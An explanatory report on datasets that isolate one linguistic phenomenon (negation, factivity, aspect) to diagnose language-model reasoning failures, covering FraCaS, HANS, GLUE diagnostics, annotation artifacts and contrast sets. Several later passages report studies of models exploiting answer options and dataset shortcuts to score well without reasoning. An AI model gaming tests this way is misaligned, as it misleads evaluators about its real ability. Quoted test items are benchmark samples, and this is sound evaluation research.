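# Controlled datasets that isolate one linguistic phenomenon to diagnose reasoning failures in language models

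## What is a dataset built around a single linguistic phenomenon?

Researchers use test sets, which are collections of questions with known answers, to find out what language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned from text. Most test sets mix many skills. A dataset built around a single linguistic phenomenon tests one feature of language that has a describable effect on meaning or form, such as negation or tense, and its makers hold everything else as steady as they can.

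The smallest working part of such a set is the minimal pair: two test items that differ only in the feature under test. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, reproduces a pair that a European research consortium wrote in the mid-1990s:

| Given sentence | Claim | Does the claim follow? |
|---|---|---|
| ITEL built MTALK in 1993. | ITEL finished MTALK in 1993. | Yes |
| ITEL was building MTALK in 1993. | ITEL finished MTALK in 1993. | Don't know |

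The two items have the same company, product, year and claim, and differ only in the verb form. "Built" means the work was finished, while "was building" means it was under way in 1993 and may have continued into 1994 or never been finished. A model that answers "yes" both times has not used the verb form to reach its answer. An unfamiliar company name could not explain the mistake, since the same name appears in the item the model got right.

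### Premise, hypothesis and label

The table follows the format of natural language inference (NLI), the task of labeling how one text, the premise, affects the truth of another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, illustrates the labels with a premise about a woman talking on the phone while standing next to a dog. The hypothesis that she is on the phone is an entailment, and the hypothesis that she is sleeping is a contradiction. The hypothesis that she is walking her dog is neutral, because she may only be standing there.

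Older papers often call the task "recognizing textual entailment". Entailment in this sense can be looser than in logic. Poliak notes that the guidelines for an early dataset told annotators to accept an inference that was very probable but not certain. For today's chat models, researchers usually phrase the task in ordinary words. For example, Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, asked their models to choose between "True", "False" and "Unknown".

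The gold label is the answer that a dataset's makers count as correct. Linguists supplied the labels for the FraCaS problems. In SNLI, a large NLI dataset from 2015, several paid online workers judged each test pair and the majority vote became the label. Choosing a label can be hard. For example, one FraCaS premise reads "Every representative and client was at the meeting", and the question is whether every representative was there. The answer is yes if the phrase means all representatives and all clients, but unknown if it means only the people who are both. By MacCartney's count, 41 of the 346 FraCaS problems have something other than a plain "yes", "no" or "don't know" as their original answer.

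A confound is anything other than the phenomenon that differs between two conditions and could explain the result. FraCaS contains an accidental example. "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail that no delegate finished the report, since somebody may have finished late. In the neighbouring problem, "Some delegates finished the survey on time" does entail that some delegates finished the survey. The pair was meant to contrast a negative sentence with a positive one, but the noun also changed from "report" to "survey". That change would not confuse a human reader, but it might confuse a model, and then nobody could tell whether the negation or the noun had caused the error. Using "report" in both sentences removes this confound.

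Researchers build a controlled dataset so that its items differ in one phenomenon and in as little else as possible. Ma and Miyao's ImperfectiveNLI, for instance, has 400 items in four conditions, which cross two kinds of verb with the presence or absence of an interruption. *CxMP* (2026), a set of minimal pairs about grammatical constructions, makes the usual argument for this design, that isolating one difference shows which features of the language a model is sensitive to.

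### Negation, factivity, tense and aspect

Negation turns a statement into one that is true when the original is false, using words such as "not", "no" and "never" or prefixes such as "un-". "The shop is not open" contradicts "The shop is open". Negation also changes which details a reader can safely drop, as in the example of the delegates and their report. Some datasets cover only one kind of negation, such as NaN-NLI, a 2022 set that focuses on negation inside part of a clause and is described in a survey of diagnostic test sets by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025). For example, "She left not long ago" contains "not" but still means that she left.

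Verbs such as "know" and "realise" are factive, meaning that their use takes the truth of the following clause for granted. "Smith knew that ITEL had won the contract" entails that ITEL won it, while the same sentence with "believed" leaves open whether ITEL won. FraCaS contains this pair. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and it usually still holds when the sentence is negated. For example, "Smith did not know that ITEL had won the contract" still conveys that ITEL won.

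Tense places an event before, at or after the moment of speaking. Aspect presents the event as complete ("built") or in progress ("was building"). Whether an event in progress implies a completed one depends on the verb. If a boy was running in the park, then he ran in the park, but if a carpenter was building a gazebo, he may never have built one. Linguists call "build a gazebo" telic because it describes an event with a built-in endpoint, and "run" atelic because any stretch of running counts as running. This contrast, known as the imperfective paradox, has puzzled semanticists since the 1970s.

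### How a controlled set differs from a general-purpose benchmark

A general-purpose benchmark is a test set that mixes many phenomena and skills and usually reports one overall score. A typical example is GLUE, which appeared in 2018 and became the standard test of language understanding. It combines existing datasets for different tasks so that researchers can compete on the whole collection. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) lists GLUE as having 415,354 items and using accuracy, the share of correct answers, as its measure. SNLI has more than half a million pairs, though much of that data is for training models rather than testing them.

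Controlled datasets vary too widely in size for size to define them. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, found that sets written by hand typically have hundreds of items. Program-generated sets run from several thousand to about a hundred thousand items, and one exceeds a million.

Controlled datasets differ from most benchmarks in where their items come from. As Belinkov and Glass point out, most benchmarks draw on collections of real text and therefore reflect how often each phenomenon naturally occurs. A sample in which few sentences depend on a factive verb will yield few questions that test one. The maker of a controlled set writes or generates as many such sentences as the comparison needs, including combinations that rarely appear in ordinary writing. Because the items are built for comparison, Ma and Miyao report accuracy separately for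 each of their four conditions. An average over all 400 items would obscure the informative differences between conditions.

*Test Suites for Natural Language Processing* (Balkan, Arnold and Meijer, 1994) distinguishes three purposes of evaluation that still apply. Diagnostic evaluation looks for a system's deficiencies, progress evaluation compares successive versions of a system, and adequacy evaluation checks whether a system meets a stated requirement. The paper assigns test suites, its term for lists of specially constructed sentences, chiefly to diagnosis, and samples of real text to adequacy. Today, a general-purpose benchmark is suited to finding out which of two models does better overall, or whether this year's version beats last year's, while a controlled set is suited to testing whether a model changes its answer when "knew" becomes "believed" and keeps it when only the names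 change.

Constructed examples and samples of real text cannot replace each other. Balkan and colleagues conceded that some constructed examples might never occur in real life, whereas the phenomena in a sample of real text are guaranteed to occur. This is still a concern. *PILAPS* (2026), a test set in two languages for meaning that depends on context, combines constructed items with items from dialogue. It cites work from 2025 in which the leading models of the time scored high on constructed items but still did worse than people in communicative settings. A good result on a controlled dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the same phenomenon in conversation.

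Poliak uses "general purpose evaluation" for tests that isolate linguistic phenomena, because they are not tied to one application. This is nearly the opposite of what "general-purpose benchmark" means in this report.

### From the test suites of the 1990s to the present

Hand-built test sets are older than neural language models. In 1987 Flickinger and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard circulated an English test suite that became well known and eventually covered about 3,000 items. The TSNLP project followed, running from December 1993 to March 1996 with funding from the European Commission. *TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, describes roughly 5,000 items each for English, French and German, under headings such as agreement, word order, negation, and tense and aspect. Its rules are those of a controlled dataset. Each item should focus on a single phenomenon, the vocabulary should be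 small and unambiguous, and the rest of the sentence should stay constant while the feature under test varies. The project made ungrammatical sentences from grammatical ones by replacing, adding or deleting a word, or by changing the word order.

The French aerospace company Aerospatiale used the project's test suite to diagnose a commercial grammar checker for French. The checker handled agreement well in both correct and faulty sentences, but it failed on complementation (which objects and clauses a word requires) and often let ungrammatical sentences pass. A developer can act on these findings far more easily than on a single percentage.

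TSNLP tested grammar. Balkan and colleagues had doubted that the method would work as well for meaning, because phenomena of meaning are harder to characterise and often depend on context. FraCaS, short for Framework for Computational Semantics, tried to apply the method to meaning under the same European Commission programme. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996), in *Using the Framework*, held that drawing inferences is central to understanding meaning, and that inference tasks are therefore the best test of it. Their test gives a system a short text and asks whether a claim follows. They insisted on including claims that do not follow, because a suite of only valid inferences would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating". A system could pass such a suite by always agreeing. Even so, by MacCartney's count, "yes" is the answer to 180 of the 346 problems in the finished set, so a program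 that always answers "yes" would get 52 per cent right.

Cooper and colleagues grouped the problems by phenomenon into nine sections. The survey by AL Jallad and colleagues lists 80 problems on quantifiers (words such as "every" and "most"), 75 on reference to time, 55 on ellipsis, 33 on plurals, 31 on comparatives, 28 on anaphora (pronouns and the like), 23 on adjectives, 13 on attitudes and 8 on verbs. The pair with "knew" and "believed" is among the 13 problems on attitudes, so one wrong answer changes that section's score by almost eight percentage points. The pair with "built" and "was building" is among the 8 on verbs. FraCaS provides examples of useful comparisons, but it has too few problems on factivity or aspect to measure how reliably a system handles either. Cooper and colleagues called their list incomplete, and their project did not include building a system that could take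 the test.

Interest then faded for about two decades. Belinkov and Glass suspect that large-scale statistical evaluation displaced the older method. The method returned, often under the name "challenge sets", when neural networks began to do very well on the large tests and nobody could easily see how. Machine translation was an early case. In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle and colleagues (2017) welcomed the much better quality of neural systems but found them opaque, whereas it had usually been clear which phenomena earlier systems handled badly. They therefore wrote English sentences to test points where English and French grammar differ, and favoured cases in which French word endings would make an error visible.

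Similar sets for NLI followed quickly. GLUE came with a diagnostic set of 1,104 pairs, and a year later HANS targeted models that judge a pair by the words its sentences share. By 2020, Poliak could list sets for negation, presupposition, tense and aspect, and more than a dozen other phenomena. The method was also used on a larger scale outside NLI. BLiMP has 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 phenomena, according to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025).

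AL Jallad and colleagues compared diagnostic sets for English, Arabic and Chinese and found no standard list of phenomena that a diagnostic should cover and no convention for naming the categories. FraCaS gives adjectives their own section, while GLUE makes them a subcategory of "predicate-argument structure". Negation is a main heading in the Chinese set CLUE, but GLUE puts negative prefixes under word meaning and the rest of negation under logic. FraCaS treats factivity under attitudes, and GLUE places it under "lexical semantics", with proper names and quantifiers. AL Jallad and colleagues would like linguists to draw up a common hierarchy, modelled on an industrial ISO standard. Without one, scores for "lexical semantics" from two different sets may be based on quite different kinds of sentence, and the only way to find out is to read the items.

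## Why can a good score on a general-purpose benchmark hide a reasoning failure?

A model can score well on a general-purpose benchmark and still fail completely on one phenomenon. This can happen when few items depend on the phenomenon, when the wording of the items reveals their labels, or when a shortcut leads to the right label almost every time.

### A rare phenomenon barely moves an average

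If 30 of the 1,000 items in an NLI benchmark have labels that depend on whether a verb is factive, a model that gets all 30 wrong can still score 97%. The loss is usually smaller. With three labels to choose from, a model that guesses at random on these items gets about 10 of them right and loses about 2 percentage points. If half of the 30 items use "knew" and the other half use "believed", a model that treats "believed" as if it meant "knew" gets the "knew" items right and loses 1.5 points.

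Slightly better performance elsewhere can cover a loss of this size. Overall accuracy here is 0.97 times the accuracy on the other items plus 0.03 times the accuracy on the factive ones:

| Model | Other 970 items | 30 factive items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: equally good at both | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |
| B: guesses on factive verbs | 90% | 33% | 88.3% |
| C: guesses on factive verbs, better elsewhere | 92% | 33% | 90.2% |

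Model C scores highest although it cannot handle factive verbs at all. Even the gap between A and B is hard to interpret, because a score near 90% on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about ±1.9 points.

Combining several datasets dilutes the failure further. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the harder successor to GLUE, gives eight tasks equal weight in the overall score. A phenomenon that decides 3% of the items in one task can change that score by less than 0.4 points.

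### Some hypotheses give away their labels

The best-known evidence on the other two problems dates from 2018 and 2019, when NLI models were far weaker than they are today. Researchers trained those models on thousands of labelled pairs, and the models gave a label without writing out any reasoning.

To create SNLI, researchers showed photo captions to crowd workers, who are paid online for small tasks. For each caption (the premise), workers wrote three sentences (the hypotheses): one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, asked whether this procedure left clues to the labels. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Poliak,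 Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network called InferSent on ten datasets. One was MultiNLI (MNLI), which used SNLI's method but took its premises from fiction, transcribed speech, government reports and other sources.

A hypothesis such as "The dog is asleep" should reveal little about its label without the premise. Both classifiers nevertheless did much better than a program that always chooses the commonest label:

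| Test data | Commonest label | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

(The InferSent figures for MNLI come from its development set, a separate portion of the data with public labels.)

The clues came from the workers' habits. An easy way to write a true sentence is to make the caption vaguer, so workers changed "dog" to "animal" and "beach" to "outdoors". They often added a reason or purpose when writing a sentence that might be true, and often used a negative word or described someone active as asleep when writing a false one. In the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues examined, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. The word "cat"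 also suggested a contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines showed workers a premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the sample neutral hypothesis. Length was also a clue to the label. Half of the neutral hypotheses had nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer, perhaps because workers wrote them by deleting words from the premise.

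Gururangan and colleagues then checked how much these clues had raised the scores of strong NLI models. They called a test item "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly without the premise, and "hard" otherwise. The best of three models, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Since guessing would give about 33%, DIIN must have used the premise for many of the hard items. But scores on the hard items don't measure reasoning alone either, because if most contradictions containing "no" count as easy, "no" becomes a clue to the other two labels among the hard items.

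A classifier can also succeed without the premise by using knowledge about the world. Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of these, SPR, it scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for that baseline. Many SPR hypotheses said that something was sentient, and the classifier had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Items that can be answered this way don't test inference from the premise. In another dataset, FN+, the clue was bad grammar, because the program that generated the false hypotheses often produced ungrammatical sentences. The classifier did no better than chance on DPR, which tests what a pronoun refers to and includes each sentence with both the right and the wrong noun in place of the pronoun.

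### Shortcuts that usually give the right answer

Removing such clues from the hypotheses would not be enough, because a model can also take shortcuts that involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, identified three that they expected NLI models to learn:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
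- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

These shortcuts work well on ordinary data. In MNLI's training set, the researchers found 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. The shortcut is right in 89% of the cases where it applies, and the exceptions make up less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training examples. At that rate, a test set of 20,000 items would contain about 13 exceptions. Even the 261 exceptions in the training set might not teach a model to compare meanings. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as when "I don't care" is followed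 by "I care". A model could get those right with a second shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern.

HANS, the set that McCoy and colleagues built, has 30,000 items generated from sentence templates. Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its items and the wrong answer on the other half. The researchers trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a Google model that was then among the best. HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance is 50%. The last three columns below show accuracy on the items where the shortcut fails:

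| Model | MNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Where the shortcut gives the right answer, all four models scored between 93% and 100%. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would produce much the same pattern, but it would get only about a third of MNLI right. The two results together suggest that the models answered "entailment" specifically when the sentences shared their words. BERT failed every item in which the subject and object change places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

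HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on it, and three people with a background in linguistics averaged 97%. But the crowd workers scored 75% on one label and 77% on the other, so their errors do not look like the models'.

McCoy and colleagues next retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%, while its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Someone who looked only at the MNLI score would have missed both the failure and the improvement. But BERT may have partly learned the templates used to build the examples. On a separate set of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", its accuracy on items where word overlap points to the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

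### GLUE's headline score and its diagnostic set

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) expected an average score to hide reasoning failures, so they published a diagnostic set alongside the benchmark in *GLUE*. They took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, and edited them slightly to make pairs that test a chosen linguistic phenomenon. They labelled each pair for entailment in both directions. To check for artifacts, they trained two hypothesis-only classifiers, one on SNLI and one on MNLI, which scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, close to chance.

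Scores on the diagnostic set are correlations between the model's labels and the gold labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than uninformed guessing. In the first results, the model with the highest GLUE average, 70.0, had a diagnostic score of 0.22. A model with a GLUE average of 66.5 had the best diagnostic score, 0.28.

By July 2019 the leading GLUE score was 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1, but the diagnostic score was only 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the human annotators. Models had improved on double negation but were at or below chance on some phenomena, including downward monotonicity, in which words such as "no" reverse the direction of an inference. "She has a dog" entails "She has a pet", but "She has no dog" does not entail "She has no pet". Instead, "She has no pet" entails "She has no dog". The 2018 models had often predicted entailment in the wrong direction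 in such cases, as if the negation were absent.

The same result soon followed on SuperGLUE. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records a score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, against 89.8 for humans, and cautions that a higher average did not mean a better result on every task. The human score was also rough. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that, for six of the tasks, it came from majority votes among five crowd workers on 100 test items, after a short training phase on 30 examples.

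### Is every single-word clue spurious?

A link between "cat" and contradiction is plainly an accident of how SNLI was made. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues more broadly that in a test of language understanding, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even if it reflects how people really use the word. For example, film reviews that contain "amazing" are usually positive, and a program for sorting reviews can reasonably use that. But "amazing" also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences, so a competent reader reads the rest of the review. If the word alone predicts the label, a model can score well without using the rest.

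"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" defines a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single word. In a three-label NLI dataset, each word would have to appear with each label a third of the time. Real datasets deviate from this balance because people write the examples. In the paper's simplified model with two labels, a writer considers balanced examples but rejects some of those in which a word appears with its less expected label. If the writer rejects these with probability r, the word appears with its expected label in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples, which is 50% when r = 0 and 56% when r = 0.2.

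Collecting more data in the same way leaves the imbalance in place and makes it easier to detect. The paper measures it with the statistic

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third in SNLI. If a word has one label 36% of the time, z is 1.8 after 1,000 occurrences and 5.7 after 10,000. The second figure passes the strict threshold, about 5, that a test of SNLI's 28,000 different words requires. By this standard SNLI has many more artifacts than earlier work had found, including common words such as "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral.

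Models had picked up these weaker clues too. When the researchers gave ALBERT, a small model trained on SNLI, only a single word, it assigned entailment a probability 14.7 points higher for words strongly associated with that label than for weakly associated words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the paper acknowledges, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

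Critics replied that correlation is the wrong criterion. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the review "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only the link with "pizza" is an artifact worth removing. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it overall, if its positive and negative uses cancel out. Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the language and the task, because statistics alone cannot separate these cases. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, apply a similar distinction to negation. A model should ignore punctuation in a review because it is irrelevant to sentiment.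 "Not" is different, because it is necessary for judging the sentiment but not sufficient.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to balancing as the remedy. They imagine a training set that labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, yet a model can memorise the four phrases and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing ever longer combinations of words would eventually leave nothing to learn. They also think that some correlations are worth learning, since people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves things out, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy.

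This last objection applies more to training data than to test data. A test set does not have to teach a model anything, and balancing its words at least rules out the simplest shortcuts. Balancing them takes care, as the pair with "built" and "was building" shows. Both items have the same hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot tell them apart. But a model could still learn to answer "don't know" whenever it sees "was" and a verb in "-ing". Adding items such as "was running", which does entail "ran", removes that shortcut.

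### Do these problems still inflate scores?

NLI data still contain artifacts. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest clues to contradiction in SNLI were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Data written by language models can contain stronger artifacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on NLI items written by GPT-4. Test items written by a chat model therefore need the same hypothesis-only check.

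These studies show that the clues exist, but not that current chat models depend on them. The closest evidence about recent models comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, the answer options without the question. All scored well above chance, whether they answered directly or reasoned first. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Reasoning raised accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was missing, compared with 27 when it was present.

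In their written reasoning, models often tried to work out the missing question, which suggests that much of this success did not come from shallow shortcuts. On ARC, their guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time when they answered correctly, against 9% when they answered wrongly. Other cases clearly involved a shortcut, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" from a list in which everything else belonged in a kitchen. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence, although it passed several consistency checks.

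Answer options can help a model even when it also sees the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did significantly better with options than without them if they could reason after seeing the options. When models could reason only before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options.

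The most recent figures come from medicine. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models with step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models were not shown the answer options. Not all of that drop reflects inflated scores, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising one, and some exam questions make little sense without their options. To test for memorisation, the study also asked models to reconstruct questions from their options. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, but they were still accurate on the rest, so memory does not explain most of their success.

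The size of these effects does not carry over to NLI. The answer options in NLI are always the same three labels, so any clue to the answer has to be in the sentences. A researcher can test whether a current model uses such clues by withholding the premise and measuring how far the model's accuracy stays above chance.

### What general-purpose benchmarks do better

Controlled sets have the opposite weakness, since they test only what their makers thought of. McCoy and colleagues had to suspect three shortcuts before they could build HANS. GLUE's makers chose the phenomena for their diagnostic set in advance and did not expect its scores to reflect performance in real applications. The main GLUE tasks come closer to real use. SuperGLUE includes BoolQ, which takes its yes/no questions from Google searches by people who were not trying to test a model.

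A broad benchmark can also expose weaknesses that nobody was looking for, if it reports each task separately. Two of the first models tested on GLUE had the same average score, 63.9. InferSent did clearly better than the other model at judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. But it scored only 4.5 at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, while the other model scored 15.7, on a scale where uninformed guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. The low score reveals a weakness with grammar, but it doesn't show which grammatical features caused it.

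## What can a controlled comparison show that an average score cannot?

A model that scores 50% on a set of yes/no questions may be guessing, always answering "yes" or overlooking the word "not". A controlled comparison can tell these explanations apart if each predicts a different pattern of scores across the conditions.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, use such a comparison to test how models reason with "probably", "might" and "must". They vary whether an inference is valid and whether the question about it is affirmative or negated. In simplified form, the four conditions and their right answers are:

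| Premise | Is it valid to conclude that Savir will probably be there? | Is it invalid to conclude that Savir will probably be there? |
|---|---|---|
| Savir must be at the party. (valid inference) | Yes | No |
| Savir might be at the party. (invalid inference) | No | Yes |

Five imaginary responders would get these percentages of the answers right:

| Responder | Valid, affirmative | Valid, negated | Invalid, affirmative | Invalid, negated | Average |
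|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always answers "yes" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Reasons well but ignores negation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Accepts every inference | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Four of the five have the same average, but no two have the same pattern of scores. The comparison needs all four conditions. A model that always answers "yes" can't be distinguished from one that accepts every inference if the questions are all affirmative, or from one that ignores negation if the inferences are all valid.

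In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models for one-word answers about legal texts and concluded that in English they favour the word "no", whichever judgment it expresses. The published counts do not support this. A model with steady judgments would answer "yes" to "Do you agree that this is a definition?" as often as it answers "no" to "Do you disagree that this is a definition?" A model that favoured "no" would give more "no" answers to the "disagree" questions than "yes" answers to the "agree" questions. GPT-4o gave almost equal numbers, with 1,476 such "no" answers and 1,417 such "yes" answers out of 3,394. The other four models gave far fewer such "no" answers than "yes" answers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave 269 and 1,289.

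### Giving credit only for whole pairs

Pair consistency is the share of pairs in which a model gets every item right. If each affirmative question is paired with its negated version, a model that always answers "yes" scores 0%, as does one that ignores negation. Random guessing scores 25%. But a model that accepts every inference still scores 50%, because it answers both questions correctly whenever the inference is valid. Pairing the "must" item with the "might" item would reveal this error. The items in each pair therefore have to differ in the feature under test.

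The same idea extends to larger groups, but the scores are lower. A model that answers 90% of items correctly, with independent errors, gets every item right in 81% of pairs and 59% of groups of five, so consistency scores are comparable only between groups of the same size.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, scored models this way on ten existing datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well took items from its test set and made small edits that usually changed the right answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In a dataset about the order of events, for instance, they changed "once she was picked" to "before she was picked", which reverses the order. Most edits needed one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took roughly a week of work.

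The models were among the best of their time. Researchers had trained them on each dataset, and they answered without written reasoning. Five of the ten results were:

| Dataset and task | Model | Original items | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES, order of events | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
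| DROP, reasoning about numbers in a text | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English, sentence structure | Biaffine + ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row is the clearest example of what whole-set scoring adds. In "demanded talks with US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser, a program that works out sentence structure, scored 95.7% on a standard test, but it almost never changed its analysis when the end of the phrase changed. It seems to have had a default analysis for each combination of words, such as "demanded talks with".

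To check whether the edited items were harder or badly written, the researchers tested themselves on four datasets, using items that other team members had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points on three datasets and by 6.8 on the fourth. In most cases, the models' scores fell much more on the same datasets. The researchers also point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but cannot confirm competence, since nobody can write every relevant variation of an item.

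Later projects have used contrast sets in other ways, some less convincing. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) reuses the BoolQ set, but shows the model the original question and its correct answer before asking the edited question. The correct answer to the edited question is always the opposite, so a model could get full marks by reversing the answer it was shown. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) uses GPT-4 and other models to write the edits, and suggests using these edits to find likely weaknesses that people then test with their own examples. Gardner and colleagues had warned that any program able to reliably change the right answer must already be able to do the task.

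Newer models also lose points when they must get a whole group right. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each in four ways. Some rewordings were logical, such as replacing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Others, such as using the passive voice, changed only the surface. The table shows how often models got the base question right, how often they got both it and one reworded version right, and how often they got all five versions right:

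| Model | Reasoning setting | Base question | Base and contrapositive | Base and double negation | Base and passive | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | none | 98.9% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | high | 96.0% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 98.9% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | high | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% | 86.6% |

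(Some rewordings do not apply to every question, so the columns cover slightly different items.)

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly every base question correctly but gave contradictory or otherwise wrong answers in two groups out of five. If errors were independent and as frequent as on the base questions, only about one group in twenty would have contained one. The passive versions caused almost no errors, so rewording alone does not explain the failures.

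A consistency score is still an average, so it can hide changes that cancel out. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with reasoning on or off, but turning reasoning on raised the share of groups it got completely right from 50% to 94% for stacked negations and lowered it from 92% to 20% for quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Gains of 14 percentage points each in propositional logic and conditional fallacies offset the rest of the quantifier loss. With reasoning on, the model answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the gold labels.

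### A benchmark on "probably", "might" and "must"

Hasan and colleagues generated 14,320 prompts from 15 templates, which cover ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. In one valid pattern, "might" follows from "probably". In one invalid pattern, the premises are that two claims are each probable, and the conclusion is that both are probably true together. The prompts also vary in names, activity and question form, such as "Is it true that…?" or "Does it follow that…?".

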